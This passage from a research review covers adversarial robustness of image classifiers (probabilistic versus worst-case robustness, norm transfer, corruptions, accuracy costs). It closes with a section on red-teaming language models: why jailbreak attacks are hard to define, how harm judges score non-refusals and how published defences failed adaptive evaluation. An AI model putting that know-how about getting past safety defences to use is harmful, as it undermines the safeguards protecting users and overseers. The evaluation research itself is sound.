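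The table shows six versions of ResNet-18 from *PRBench*, all trained on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and "AutoAttack" is accuracy under the standard set of four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Tail average (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
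| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% |
| Hybrid, AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced KL-PGD, a variant whose attack searches for the point where the network's output differs most from its output on the original image. Training then uses the ordinary cross-entropy at that point.

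The gap is clearest for the ordinary network, which fails on every test image under attack but classifies 97.64% of noisy copies correctly. Both figures appear to describe the same ball around each image. The noise radius, which the table rounds to 0.03, is 8/255, the same radius used in adversarial training. *PRBench* gives the attack radius only as γ, its general symbol for the radius, so 8/255 is an inference for the attacks. The 46.34% accuracy supports this inference, because Croce and Hein measured a similar accuracy at 8/255 on the network of Mądry and colleagues.

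The ordinary network's failures under noise are concentrated in a few images. For 5% of the images it classifies correctly without noise, it fails on more than a tenth of the noisy copies, and these images account for at least 47% of all its failures. In the linear example, an image fails this often only if its margin is below about 1.3% of the worst-case shift, so these images probably lie very close to a decision boundary.

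The gap also varies between networks. ViT-L, a large transformer pretrained on other images, correctly classifies 99.3% of noisy copies at the same radius but scores 0.0% under AutoAttack. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10, a larger and more varied collection with the same ten categories, correctly classifies only 66.83% of noisy copies, so a network that fails at the worst point can also fail at many others.

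### Which images count?

The noise scores in the table leave out every image that the network gets wrong before any noise. The attack scores count all test images. Multiplying each noise score by the accuracy on unaltered images puts them on the same footing, and gives the share of the test set that a network gets right both before and after the noise:

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
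|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

This changes the ranking. At a radius of 0.03, PGD training had a higher noise score than ordinary training, but it now comes last, nine points behind. It overtakes ordinary training only at larger radii. The network trained on Gaussian noise matches or beats PGD training at all three radii.

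Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave out misclassified images because an image that stays misclassified under noise is "robustly wrong", and the network shouldn't get credit for it. That justifies giving the image no credit, but excluding it means the network loses nothing by failing on hard images. One of the papers they cite in support says that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero, which is how the second table treats it.

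Their overfitting figures also seem to use the wider count. They report that the PGD-trained network's noise score at radius 0.03 is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, and adding 11.4 points to 99.63% would give an impossible score of 111%.

### Between the average and the maximum

Probabilistic robustness measures how often errors occur but not how severe they are. Two families of measures use the loss instead, and range from its average over the ball to its maximum.

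Leslie Rice and colleagues proposed the first family in 2021. It raises the loss to a power q, averages over random perturbations, and takes the q-th root:

**q-norm = (E[L^q])^(1/q)**

With q = 1, the q-norm of the loss is the average loss. As q grows, high losses dominate, and in the limit the q-norm is the loss at the most-adversarial example, provided the noise can reach every part of the ball.

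The second family averages only the worst share ρ of the perturbations. Its name in finance is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, brought it to this problem. The formula does not require sorting the perturbations:

**CVaR = min over α of [ α + E[max(L − α, 0)] / ρ ]**

At the minimum, α is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest. When ρ = 1, the result is the average loss, and as ρ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum loss.

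Suppose that 999 of 1,000 equally likely perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 10. The average is 0.11. The worst 1% consists of ten perturbations, nine with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 10, so their average is 1.09. For q = 10, the large loss contributes 10^10/1,000 = 10^7 and the others almost nothing, and the tenth root of 10^7 is 5.0. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with one bad perturbation in a million:

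| Measure | One in 1,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Entropic value at risk, 1% | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| q-norm, q = 100 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

Entropic value at risk, an upper bound on the tail average, gives exponentially more weight to higher losses. Tianle Zhang and colleagues used it for training in 2024.

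The measures differ most in how they treat rare failures. The tail average barely reflects failures much rarer than ρ. A q-norm can still reflect them, but only if q is large enough. For the norm to reach half the maximum loss, q has to be about log₂(1/p), where p is the share of bad perturbations. That makes q about 10 if one perturbation in 1,000 is bad, and about 20 if one in a million is. In the linear example, where the model is wrong on less than 10^−167 of the ball, q has to be at least 555.

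A high q also makes the q-norm harder to estimate. A thousand random draws will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure, and the estimated q-norm is then 0.1 for every q. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampler that drifts towards high-loss points, which brings back the difficulty of finding them.

### Is worst-case training too strict?

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training is overly conservative because it gives up accuracy on ordinary images to prevent failures at a few extreme points. They would require a model to withstand most perturbations rather than all.

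In the linear example, the classifier needs a margin of 3,072ε to withstand every perturbation in the box, but only about 75ε, or 2.33 standard deviations, to withstand 99% of uniform noise. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million still requires only about 152ε, a twentieth of the worst-case margin.

PGD training also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images, by 11 points in the table above. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied how much weight robustness got in training. For both sizes, more weight on robustness increased robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

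Robey and colleagues propose training on the tail average instead. In the version that *PRBench* tested, each training step draws 20 random perturbations of an image, finds the threshold α, and lowers the loss only on the perturbations whose loss exceeds it. Random draws almost never land on the rare points that an attack finds, so there is little reason to expect this training to help against attacks.

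Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the tail-trained network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. A gap that wide between two gradient attacks is a sign that PGD was failing, so the 33.45% should not count as partial robustness. The method also took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had reported that it needed considerably less computation than adversarial training.

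More surprisingly, it handled noise worse than adversarial training did, even though noise is what it targets. The same was true of most methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore propose what they call a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for separate methods because adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness as a side effect. They do not consider the other methods obsolete, and note that these keep higher accuracy on unaltered images and overfit less.

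Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 points, which makes "for free" hard to accept. When all images are counted, simple noise training is the better choice for small noise, and it takes a tenth as long as PGD training. The hypothesis holds up better for large noise, where the adversarially trained networks lose accuracy much more slowly.

Several of the same researchers developed the hybrid method, AT-PR. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the resulting error that lies farthest from its nearest decision boundary. That point sits in the widest region of errors, which random noise is most likely to hit, and it need not have the highest loss. Compared with PGD training, AT-PR had 2.5 points higher ordinary accuracy and 2.3 points lower accuracy under AutoAttack, but it took five times as long.

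### Giving extreme points less weight

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, take a different route to the same goal. Two of the three also worked on *PRBench*. Their method, PAT, starts from a bound on the failure rate. The paper derives it from the distance between two probability distributions, but it simplifies to this:

**P(error under noise) ≤ (average loss under noise) / (lowest loss at any error)**

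An error always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If the single bad perturbation in 1,000 is the only error in the earlier example, this bound is 0.11/0.69, or 16%, while the true rate is 0.1%. The bound is loose, but reducing the average loss lowers it.

PAT starts from a random image and takes 100 steps that raise the loss and reduce the distance to the original, adding a little randomness at each step. This produces a variety of high-loss points, which are much more common than they would be if PAT sampled the noise directly. To correct for that, PAT multiplies each point's loss by a weight proportional to exp(−β × loss), so the highest-loss points count for less.

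With β = 0.42, the correction would be exact for many samples of one image, and PAT would amount to training on plain noise. The experiments use β = 0.001, because PAT draws only one point per image and a large β would put nearly all the weight on the easiest images. With β = 0.001, a point with a loss of 10 gets only 0.9% less weight than a point with a loss of 1, compared with 98% less under the exact correction.

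| | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PAT, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | PAT, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.00% | 82.44% | 49.55% | 49.95% |
| 20-step PGD attack, 8/255 | 45.80% | 32.53% | 24.04% | 17.26% |
| Noise, radius 0.1 | 95.26% | 95.53% | 92.06% | 92.28% |
| Noise, radius 0.2 | 77.03% | 80.62% | 58.99% | 67.12% |

The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and the CIFAR-100 network is a WRN-50-2, a wider design. PAT had the highest noise score in all 16 of the paper's comparisons, which covered two networks, two datasets and four radii. The gains are small at a radius of 0.1 and larger at 0.2, which is more than six times the attack's radius. The gains remain when misclassified images count as failures, because PAT's ordinary accuracy is slightly higher than PGD training's in both cases shown.

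Whether the weights caused the improvement is less clear. Without them, the same sampling method scored 79.81% on CIFAR-10 and 63.98% on CIFAR-100 at radius 0.2, so most of the improvement came from the sampling. Adding the weights to ordinary PGD training raised the CIFAR-100 score by 3.2 points but lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 1.1 points. In one case, adding them to single-step training raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 42.63%. Weights that differ by about 1% are unlikely to have caused such a jump. Single-step training is known to collapse in some runs but not others, and the paper gives only one figure per setting.

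The comparison also omits training on plain noise, which the bound supports and which did well on *PRBench*. PAT is evidence that adversarial training can be adjusted to do better on heavy noise, though it loses 7 to 13 points under attack in the cases shown. The results don't show whether a designer who cares only about noise should use adversarial training at all.

### The noise distribution is a choice

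Everything in this family of measures depends on which perturbations are likely, and somebody has to decide that. The two-input classifier with score 3a − 4b shows how much can depend on it. The ball stays the same in every row, with each input moving by at most 0.2 from (0.5, 0.2):

| How the noise moves the inputs | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Independently, by any amount up to 0.2 | 13% |
| Independently, always by the full 0.2 | 25% |
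| Together, by the same amount | 0% |
| By the same amount in opposite directions | 25% |

The most-adversarial example is (0.3, 0.4) throughout, because its definition does not mention probability.

The type of noise also affects measured accuracy in real networks. At a radius of 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* still classifies 47.07% of copies correctly with uniform noise, 30.6% with Gaussian noise and 29.79% with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The type of noise can also change which training method looks better. Across all test images, the network trained on Gaussian noise and the PGD-trained network are nearly equal under uniform noise of that size, at 79.6% and 79.5%, but under Gaussian noise the PGD-trained network leads by 76.7% to 65.8%.

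In 2025, some researchers tried to avoid choosing a noise distribution by having an optimiser search for the one on which the model does worst. The search must be restricted, because if any distribution on the ball is allowed, the worst one puts all its probability on the most-adversarial example, and the average loss equals the adversarial loss.

A natural limit is that no perturbation may become more than k times as likely as it was under the original noise. The highest average loss under such a distribution equals the average loss over the worst 1/k of the perturbations, so the tail average already protects against a moderately wrong choice of noise. In the example with 1,000 perturbations and k = 100, the worst distribution gives the bad perturbation a probability of 10%, and the average loss is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, as before.

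Under the same limit, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. For the two-input classifier, k = 8 can raise the failure rate from 13% to 100%. For the classifier with 3,072 inputs, the failure rate stays below 10^−158 even under a distribution that makes some perturbations a billion times more likely.

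## Does worst-case robustness carry over to ordinary errors and real attackers?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually measures accuracy under changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. Fog, stickers and dead pixels change some values by far more, and so can an attacker who doesn't mind if people notice. High robust accuracy is of limited practical use unless it also predicts how a model handles these larger changes.

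### Other norms

*Auto-ART* reports that ten CIFAR-10 models trained for l-infinity lost an average of 23.5 percentage points of accuracy in the worst of several norms. This figure is hard to rely on. The l1 test used a single attack, and the paper lists four l1 radii from 1 to 10 without stating which one the figure refers to. The paper also has no table of each model's scores. Its abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives that gap as 11.2 points and uses 23.5 for the drop from l-infinity accuracy.

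*Adversarial Frontiers* gives better evidence. It attacked 30 robust models with groups of strong attacks, using up to 12,000 passes through the model per image. The table shows its average CIFAR-10 results, grouped by the norm used in training. The radii are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1.

| Norm used in training | Models | Accuracy under l-infinity | Accuracy under l2 | Accuracy under l1 |
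|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 11 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 9.6% |
| l2 | 4 | 37.8% | 73.6% | 33.6% |
| l1 | 1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1 | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The first row leaves out a twelfth model, which scored zero in every norm. The other eleven stay robust under l2 but lose 51 points under l1, more than twice the drop that *Auto-ART* reports. The l1 attack in *Auto-ART* was probably too weak, or its radius too small, to show the full loss.

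The ten ImageNet models, all l-infinity-trained, seem to do better under l1 attacks, but the l1 radius of 40 was small for images of that size. Five models kept 32% to 41% accuracy, and the other five kept 2% to 8%. An l-infinity attacker who changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 makes a total change of about 2,360, so an l1 radius of 40 allows less than 2% of that. On CIFAR-10 the figure is 12%. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, used an l1 radius of 255 on four l-infinity-trained ImageNet networks, and none kept more than 3.1% accuracy.

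The l1 and l-infinity norms allow very different changes. With an l1 budget of 12, an attacker can change twelve of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1, whereas l-infinity training at 8/255 changes each value by at most 8/255. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) found that, at the radii it used, none of the l1 adversarial examples lay inside the l-infinity ball, and vice versa.

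### Why one norm's protection can be another's weakness

A small artificial problem shows how severe the conflict can be. Each input has one strong value and 1,000 weak ones. The strong value is +1 or −1 and matches the label's sign 95% of the time. Each weak value averages +0.1 for positive labels and −0.1 for negative ones, but random noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes it a poor predictor on its own. The average of all 1,000 weak values gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

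An l-infinity attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak value by 0.2, making them look exactly like those of the opposite class, but can hardly move the strong value. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong value but can change the average of the weak ones by only 0.002. A model that relies on the strong value therefore withstands the l-infinity attack and fails under l1, while a model that relies on the weak values does the opposite.

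No model can withstand both the l1 and l-infinity attacks, because a positive input after the l1 attack looks just like a negative input after the l-infinity attack, and any answer is wrong for one of them. If the two labels are equally common and the attacker may use either attack, no model can be right more than half the time. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a trade-off of this kind, in which a classifier can gain some robustness to either norm by giving up some features, but can't gain robustness to both.

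Results on photographs are much better than this. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 against l-infinity attacks, and its accuracy was 48.1% under those attacks but 6.3% under l1 attacks. When each training step instead used whichever of three norms produced the highest loss, accuracy was 45.7% under l-infinity and 48.6% under l1. The network classified 44.0% of images correctly under all three attacks. This training lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.6 points and took about three times the computation.

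A method that needs less computation attacks in only one norm per batch, either l1 or l-infinity, and gains l2 robustness with almost no extra work. A linear model's score at a mixture of two points lies between its scores at those points, so a linear model that is right throughout the l1 and l-infinity balls is also right on every mixture of their points. These mixtures include an l2 ball of radius about 0.6, while the l1 and l-infinity balls alone contain one of radius only 0.22. The prediction held up well for deep networks, even though they are not linear. Three passes of this training over the data raised a large published model's l1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3% and its l2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2%, but lowered its l-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%.

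So robustness transfers poorly between norms mostly because of what designers choose to train against, at least for these three norms. The poor transfer still makes rankings under a single norm a weak guide to general robustness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under l-infinity was in the bottom half under l0 (which counts changed pixels), l1 and l2. The model trained for l1 ranked near the top under l0, l1 and l2 but near the bottom under l-infinity.

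Even within one norm, the ranking of the models depends on the radius ε. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied ε under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places.

### Ordinary corruptions

Unlike an attacker's changes, the image corruption caused by weather or cheap cameras isn't chosen to do the most harm. The standard test for such corruption is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The model's score is its average accuracy over all corruptions and severity levels.

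Croce and Hein measured this average for several versions of one network design. They also ran eight attacks that none of the networks had trained against, including artificial fog and snow optimised to cause errors, and unrestricted changes to a small patch of the image.

| Training | Unaltered | Ordinary corruptions | Fog attack | Snow attack | Patch attack | Average of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
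| Ordinary | 94.4% | 71.6% | 47.3% | 3.9% | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| l-infinity | 81.9% | 72.6% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 21.6% | 30.5% |
| l2 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 44.9% | 22.1% | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| l1 and l-infinity | 79.1% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 33.4% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

Ordinary corruptions lowered the accuracy of the normally trained network by 22.8 points and that of the l-infinity-trained network by only 9.3. But the l-infinity-trained network was so much less accurate on clean inputs that it ended just one point ahead. The l2-trained network did better, finishing 7.6 points ahead of the normally trained one. Robustness in a small ball carries over to ordinary corruptions here, though l-infinity, the most popular choice of ball, gives the least benefit of the three single norms.

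Worst-case robustness also carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but only partly. All the robust networks did much better on average than the ordinary one. But when an image counted only if the network classified it correctly under all eight attacks, l-infinity training scored 2.0% and combined l1 and l-infinity training scored 15.9%. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) similarly found that, on ImageNet, l-infinity training protected less well than l2 training against other types of attack.

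The fog column shows that adversarial training makes the network do worse on foggy images, and a 2019 paper by Dong Yin and colleagues, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offers an explanation. Any image is a sum of patterns, some varying quickly from pixel to pixel and others slowly across the whole picture. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on the fast patterns. This helps against noise, which adds fast patterns, and against many kinds of blur, which remove them. Fog and low contrast disturb the slow patterns, on which the network now depends more heavily, and Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training increased errors on images with either kind of corruption.

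For l2, worst-case robustness should be linked to robustness to random noise, since a more distant decision boundary generally means fewer errors in noise. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that worst-case distance does not support the same inference about changes that the norm does not describe, such as fog.

### New photographs and newer models

Synthetic corruptions only approximate the variety of real images, so researchers test natural shifts by collecting new pictures of the same kinds of objects. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) uses four such collections for ImageNet: a repeat of the original data collection, sketches, artistic renditions, and ObjectNet, which was designed to control for biases in the original photographs.

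In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models across natural and synthetic shifts. A model's accuracy on the original test set largely predicted its accuracy on new photographs. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied data. Robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, added little to the prediction.

Worst-case robustness carries over to new pictures when the attack stays the same. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted versions of that dataset.

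These results come mostly from models trained on a single curated dataset. Many current models learn from billions of web images, where blur, noise and compression are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar distortions. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them.

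A large transformer trained on web data classified 99.8% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. Training on the distortions raised these scores to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the altered images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. People had been far ahead of models a few years earlier, but the best models now matched or beat the best human observers across the distortions. The models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's.

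We can infer little from that progress about how a network performs at the worst point in a small ball around an input, since a network such as the ViT-L in *PRBench* can handle random noise very well and still fail under every attack.

Corruptions still harm newer systems, and noise can be the worst of them. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) tested a model that labels every pixel of a scene. The model's score fell from 82.34 under the mildest Gaussian noise to 47.50 under the strongest, while weather and digital effects did comparatively little harm. Adversarial training has helped most against noise, so it might still be useful for such models, but the paper doesn't test this.

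*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests adversarially trained transformers under distribution shift. Its method, SAFT, had the highest accuracy under PGD on every shifted test set, but it lost a smaller share of its ordinary accuracy to the shift than full adversarial training did on only three of five benchmarks. The network with the highest accuracy under attack is therefore not always the one that loses the least ordinary accuracy when the data change.

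Adversarial training can even make a distribution shift more harmful. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies training data with a misleading correlation that holds for 95% of examples and disappears in the test data. The paper describes earlier findings that adversarial training reduces accuracy under such a shift, but shows that adversarial perturbations can also increase accuracy under certain conditions.

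The artificial problem shows one way the harm could arise. A value that is hard for an attacker to change may still stop predicting the label in new images. Suppose the strong value is the colour of the background, which matches the label in 95% of training images but only half of new ones. Training for l-infinity teaches the model to rely on the background, because the attacker can't change it much, so accuracy on new images drops to 50%. A model that used the weak values would still be 99.9% accurate.

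### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report ordinary accuracy, but seldom next to that of a comparable network without adversarial training. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for the 186 models on RobustBench's four rankings, matching 184 of them to an ordinary network of the same or a related design:

| Ranking | Robust models | Mean difference in ordinary accuracy | Same, exact matches only |
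|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points (30 models) |

On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, the average robust model misclassifies about 12.5% of unaltered images, compared with about 5% for its ordinary counterpart. Only two of the 184 models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a percentage point.

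More than half of the matches pair a robust model with a standard model of a related design rather than the same one, which matters most on CIFAR-100. The comparison may also favor the robust models, because about a quarter of those on the main CIFAR-10 ranking used extra training data, and the standard ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe although better ones exist.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

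Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data, no training method can make a model robust without reducing its accuracy. Their example has the same structure as the artificial problem with one strong and 1,000 weak values. The most accurate models rely on the weak values, which are the ones an l-infinity attacker can reverse.

After that attack, a positive input whose strong value is right looks just like an unaltered negative input whose strong value is wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of positive inputs and the second 5% of negative ones. A model must give both the same answer, so it can protect the 95% only by getting the 5% wrong. If p is how often the strong value matches the label, this gives a limit for any model:

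**robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ordinary error rate**

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and a model with 99.9% ordinary accuracy can have at most 1.9%. A model that uses only the strong value has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof applies to a particular distribution, which photographs may not resemble. As p approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the conflict disappears. For real images, p corresponds to how often the cues that survive an attack are enough to identify the object. People can identify objects from such cues most of the time, which suggests that p is high. But it is below 1 at 8/255, because some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues checked also misled people.

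Bunzel's figures support the view that much of the current loss in accuracy comes from data and training. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 ranking average 93.65% ordinary accuracy, six points above the average of all 98 models, whereas a fixed trade-off should make the most robust models the least accurate. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

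Yet those gains came with better data, larger networks and new designs, so a designer whose data and network are fixed still faces the conflict. Robey's experiments show it within a single design. MixedNUTS, the CIFAR-10 model closest to the best ordinary accuracy, partly avoids the conflict by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and it is still 4.27 points below that best accuracy. Some drop in ordinary accuracy at 8/255 is probably unavoidable, but the averages in the table are a poor estimate of its size.

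### Who attacks inside the ball?

The security argument for the ball assumes that an attacker must keep each change tiny. Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for practical situations in which an attacker must start from a given image and may alter it only imperceptibly, and found few convincing ones. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it. Someone uploading forbidden pictures can usually choose among many and edit them visibly, as long as they still serve their purpose.

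Such an attacker may not need to edit anything because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, they can look for an ordinary input that the model already gets wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier. If the attacker can draw freely on images like those in the CIFAR-10 test set, they have about two and a half times as many errors to choose from with the average robust model as with its ordinary counterpart.

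In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, which uses machine learning to judge a page's appearance. The pages' makers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping or hiding a company's logo. These changes are easy to see, need no knowledge of the model, and lie far outside any standard perturbation ball.

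Optimised attacks can work on physical objects. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. Anish Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Athalye's team averaged gradients over random views of the turtle, and researchers later used the same idea to defeat randomised defences.

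These cases show that gradient attacks are more than a laboratory exercise, but they are weaker evidence that real attackers stay within the small ball. Both groups had full access to the classifiers they fooled, and the stickers were easy to see. A sticker is closer to the patch attack in Croce and Hein's table, which left the ordinary network with 8.1% accuracy, the l-infinity-trained one with 21.6% and the one trained in two norms with 37.7%. Training inside small balls therefore gave some protection against large local changes, but most attacks still succeeded.

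Many researchers who accept the criticism defend the ball as a minimal test. An attacker who is allowed to make any change that preserves an image's meaning is also allowed to make a tiny one, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails under the broader threat model. If researchers cannot solve this easier problem, they are unlikely to solve the harder one. The ball is also precisely defined, so researchers can compare attacks and sometimes prove that no attack inside it will work.

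The logic is sound for an attacker who controls every pixel, but it is much less persuasive as a rule for choosing models, because a model can do badly on the minimal test and well on others. The l1-trained network in *Adversarial Frontiers* would look like a poor choice on an l-infinity ranking, although it is among the best in the other three norms. Failing the test also doesn't establish that a particular system is in danger. A filter that accepts image files from strangers may receive an image in which someone has adjusted all the pixels by a few brightness steps, but a roadside camera never does.

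There is little evidence on how often attackers use each kind of change. *Auto-ART* audited nine works on robustness evaluation and found no field studies of attacks on systems in use. The phishing pages are a rare exception, but crude changes were enough there. If detectors learned to handle blurred and cropped logos, attackers would have more reason to compute gradients, so their current methods may not predict what they would do against a stronger model.

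## What replaces the ball when the input is text or an agent's situation?

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one step in 255, but words have no equally small step. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", which reverses the meaning. Rewording the original as "the medicine has stopped being dangerous" keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word. A ball of small edits therefore contains texts with different correct answers and leaves out harmless rewordings.

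Gradients are also less useful for text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) gives this as the reason attackers cannot apply gradient methods directly to a language model's input.

### Why the worst output is hard to define

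A classifier has one right answer for each input, so cross-entropy can rank its errors. A general-purpose language model writes free text, and most requests have many good answers and many bad ones. If the worst output is the most harmful one, finding it requires a definition of harm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models.

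It is hard to define what limits to put on the attacker, as well as what counts as harm. In image attacks, the ball keeps the input close to an original image. But a rule that a model must never give dangerous instructions applies to every input, so there is no original to stay close to. Researchers therefore usually allow any input, which makes attacks hard to compare.

Searching over text is harder than searching over images because methods that choose among tokens do little better than random search. Automated attacks find higher-loss inputs than people do for image models, but according to Rando and colleagues, people still find higher-loss inputs than automated methods do for language models. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence that a language model is safe.

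Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is useless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that published language-model defences performed much worse under adaptive evaluation than their designers had first reported.

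Some researchers reply that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. The full title of their paper goes further and denies that the field is making any progress. Their argument supports a weaker claim, because progress may exist even if it is hard to measure. They recommend studying narrower problems that can be defined formally, as the ball once defined the problem for images.

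### Edits, paraphrases and internal balls

The most direct substitute for the ball is the set of texts within a fixed number of edits of the original. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. A 100-character sentence written with 26 letters and a space has about 5,300 neighbours at distance one, so a tester can run a classifier on all of them and find the one with the highest loss. At distance two there are roughly 14 million, and each further edit multiplies the number again.

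Larger distances need a proof, but interval propagation fails for text. If any character may change, the intervals have to cover every character at every position, so they include every sentence of that length. Insertions and deletions also change the length, which intervals cannot represent. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead calculates a limit on how much one edit can change the true label's lead over another label. If that limit is 1 and the lead is 2.5, two edits cannot cause an error. On a collection of news articles, the method certified 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. It works for convolutional classifiers, which are far simpler than current language models, and Levenshtein distance still counts "now" and "not" as close.

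A paraphrase set avoids that problem by listing rewordings with the same meaning, but somebody has to check them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a language model to reword 285 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a painting out of the rain first. The researchers dropped every rewording that either of two judges rejected, leaving 262, and found no changed meanings in the 50 they read themselves. The rewording did not reliably shift the average choices of the four models they tested. However, opposite changes on different dilemmas cancel in an average, and you can't learn much about the worst wording from one paraphrase per dilemma.

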